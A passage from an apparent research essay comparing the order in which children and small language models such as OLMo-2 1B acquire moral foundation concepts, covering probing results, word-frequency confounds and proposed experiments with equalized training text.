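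These four foundations form six pairs. Children and the model agree on the order of three pairs, since loyalty comes after each of the others in both. They disagree on two, because authority comes before care and fairness in the model but after them in children. The remaining pair, care and fairness, is a tie. A random order would match the children's about as well. Authority was also the easiest foundation to separate in the fully trained base models studied in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, perhaps because web text contains far more about courts, governments and police than conversations with toddlers do.

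The timing looks quite different for intentions. The transfer test on OLMo-2 1B, which includes pairs that differ in motive, began to succeed soon after the single-word onset, whereas children learn words like "naughty" years before they reliably put intention ahead of outcome. But the probe only has to tell two motives apart, while Piaget's children had to weigh a motive against the damage done, such as fifteen broken cups. A comparable test for models would pair a well-meant act that causes great harm with a deliberate wrong that causes little, and repeat this at each checkpoint. No study has dated when models begin to represent the distinction between morality and convention, so they can't yet be compared with the three-year-olds Smetana studied.

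### How the two kinds of learner differ

According to Frank, a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three. OLMo-2 1B processes more than that in its first 30 training steps, so even its first trained checkpoint has processed more words than a three-year-old has heard.

The language children hear differs from a model's training text in content as much as in amount. Children hear short remarks about things in front of them, mostly from a few people. Feng and Frank trained models on 100,000 words from the home recordings of each of 16 children, and every model predicted speech from its own child's household better than the others. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from words missing from the model's training sample, while scores on grammar tests hardly depended on the household. Moral words other than "help" and "hurt" are fairly rare in such speech, so the order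 in which children learn them may vary between families more than the order in which they learn grammar.

Children learn about harm from experience as well as language, such as when they feel pain, see another child cry or get told off. On Turiel's account, such experiences help them distinguish a moral wrong from a broken convention, because hitting has a victim whether or not a rule forbids it. A language model has only descriptions of pain and punishment. Chang and Bergen found that children learn words for things they can see and touch earlier than word frequency predicts, but models don't. This suggests that direct experience affects the order in which words are learned. Children might also learn words for bodily harm earlier than frequency predicts.

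Finally, the two kinds of study measure different things. Ramezani and colleagues count what children say, while a probe detects information that a model may never express. Reblitz-Richardson's probes can decode all six foundations from OLMo-2 1B, but they don't measure how often the model would write about each one. Children's speech is better compared with text that a model generates. Probe results are better compared with tests of what children understand before they can say it.

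### Could frequency explain a match?

If a better study found that children and models learn moral concepts in the same order, word frequency would be the first explanation to rule out. Frequency accounts for nearly all of the variation in when models learn ordinary words, and the order found in children is largely a ranking by frequency. A model trained on the same conversations would probably learn care words first just because "help" is so common in them.

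Ramezani and colleagues report that overall word frequency and the usual age of learning each word don't explain the order in which children start using different kinds of moral words. Fairness words, for example, are not typically learned earlier than loyalty words. This is evidence that the pattern reflects what children choose to talk about, but it doesn't show that they grasp fairness before loyalty.

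Researchers could test whether frequency explains the order in which models learn moral foundations by changing how common each foundation is in the training text. They could train several small models from different seeds on caretakers' speech, then train matching models on versions of that speech in which care, fairness, authority and loyalty are equally common, or in which loyalty is the most common. At each checkpoint they would test all four foundations with minimal pairs of similar concreteness and lexical floor. If frequency alone sets the order, the order should disappear in models trained on the equalized text and change when loyalty is most common. If care still comes first, something else about care must make it easier to learn from text.

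Frank has released GPT-2 models trained on 0.5 to 24 million words of speech to children, so the half of the experiment that uses unaltered data could start now. The half that uses altered data is harder, because loyalty is so rare in CHILDES that making the other moral foundations equally rare might leave only a few hundred examples of each. Generated conversations, like those Feng and Frank used alongside real recordings, could provide more examples.

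Researchers can't rewrite what children hear, but families already differ in how often they talk about fairness and loyalty. Researchers could measure how often caretakers mention each idea, then test when their children understand it, controlling for vocabulary and age. If children who hear more about loyalty understand it before fairness, frequency affects the order for children too. If they understand fairness first regardless, children and models could still learn the two ideas in the same order, but for different reasons.
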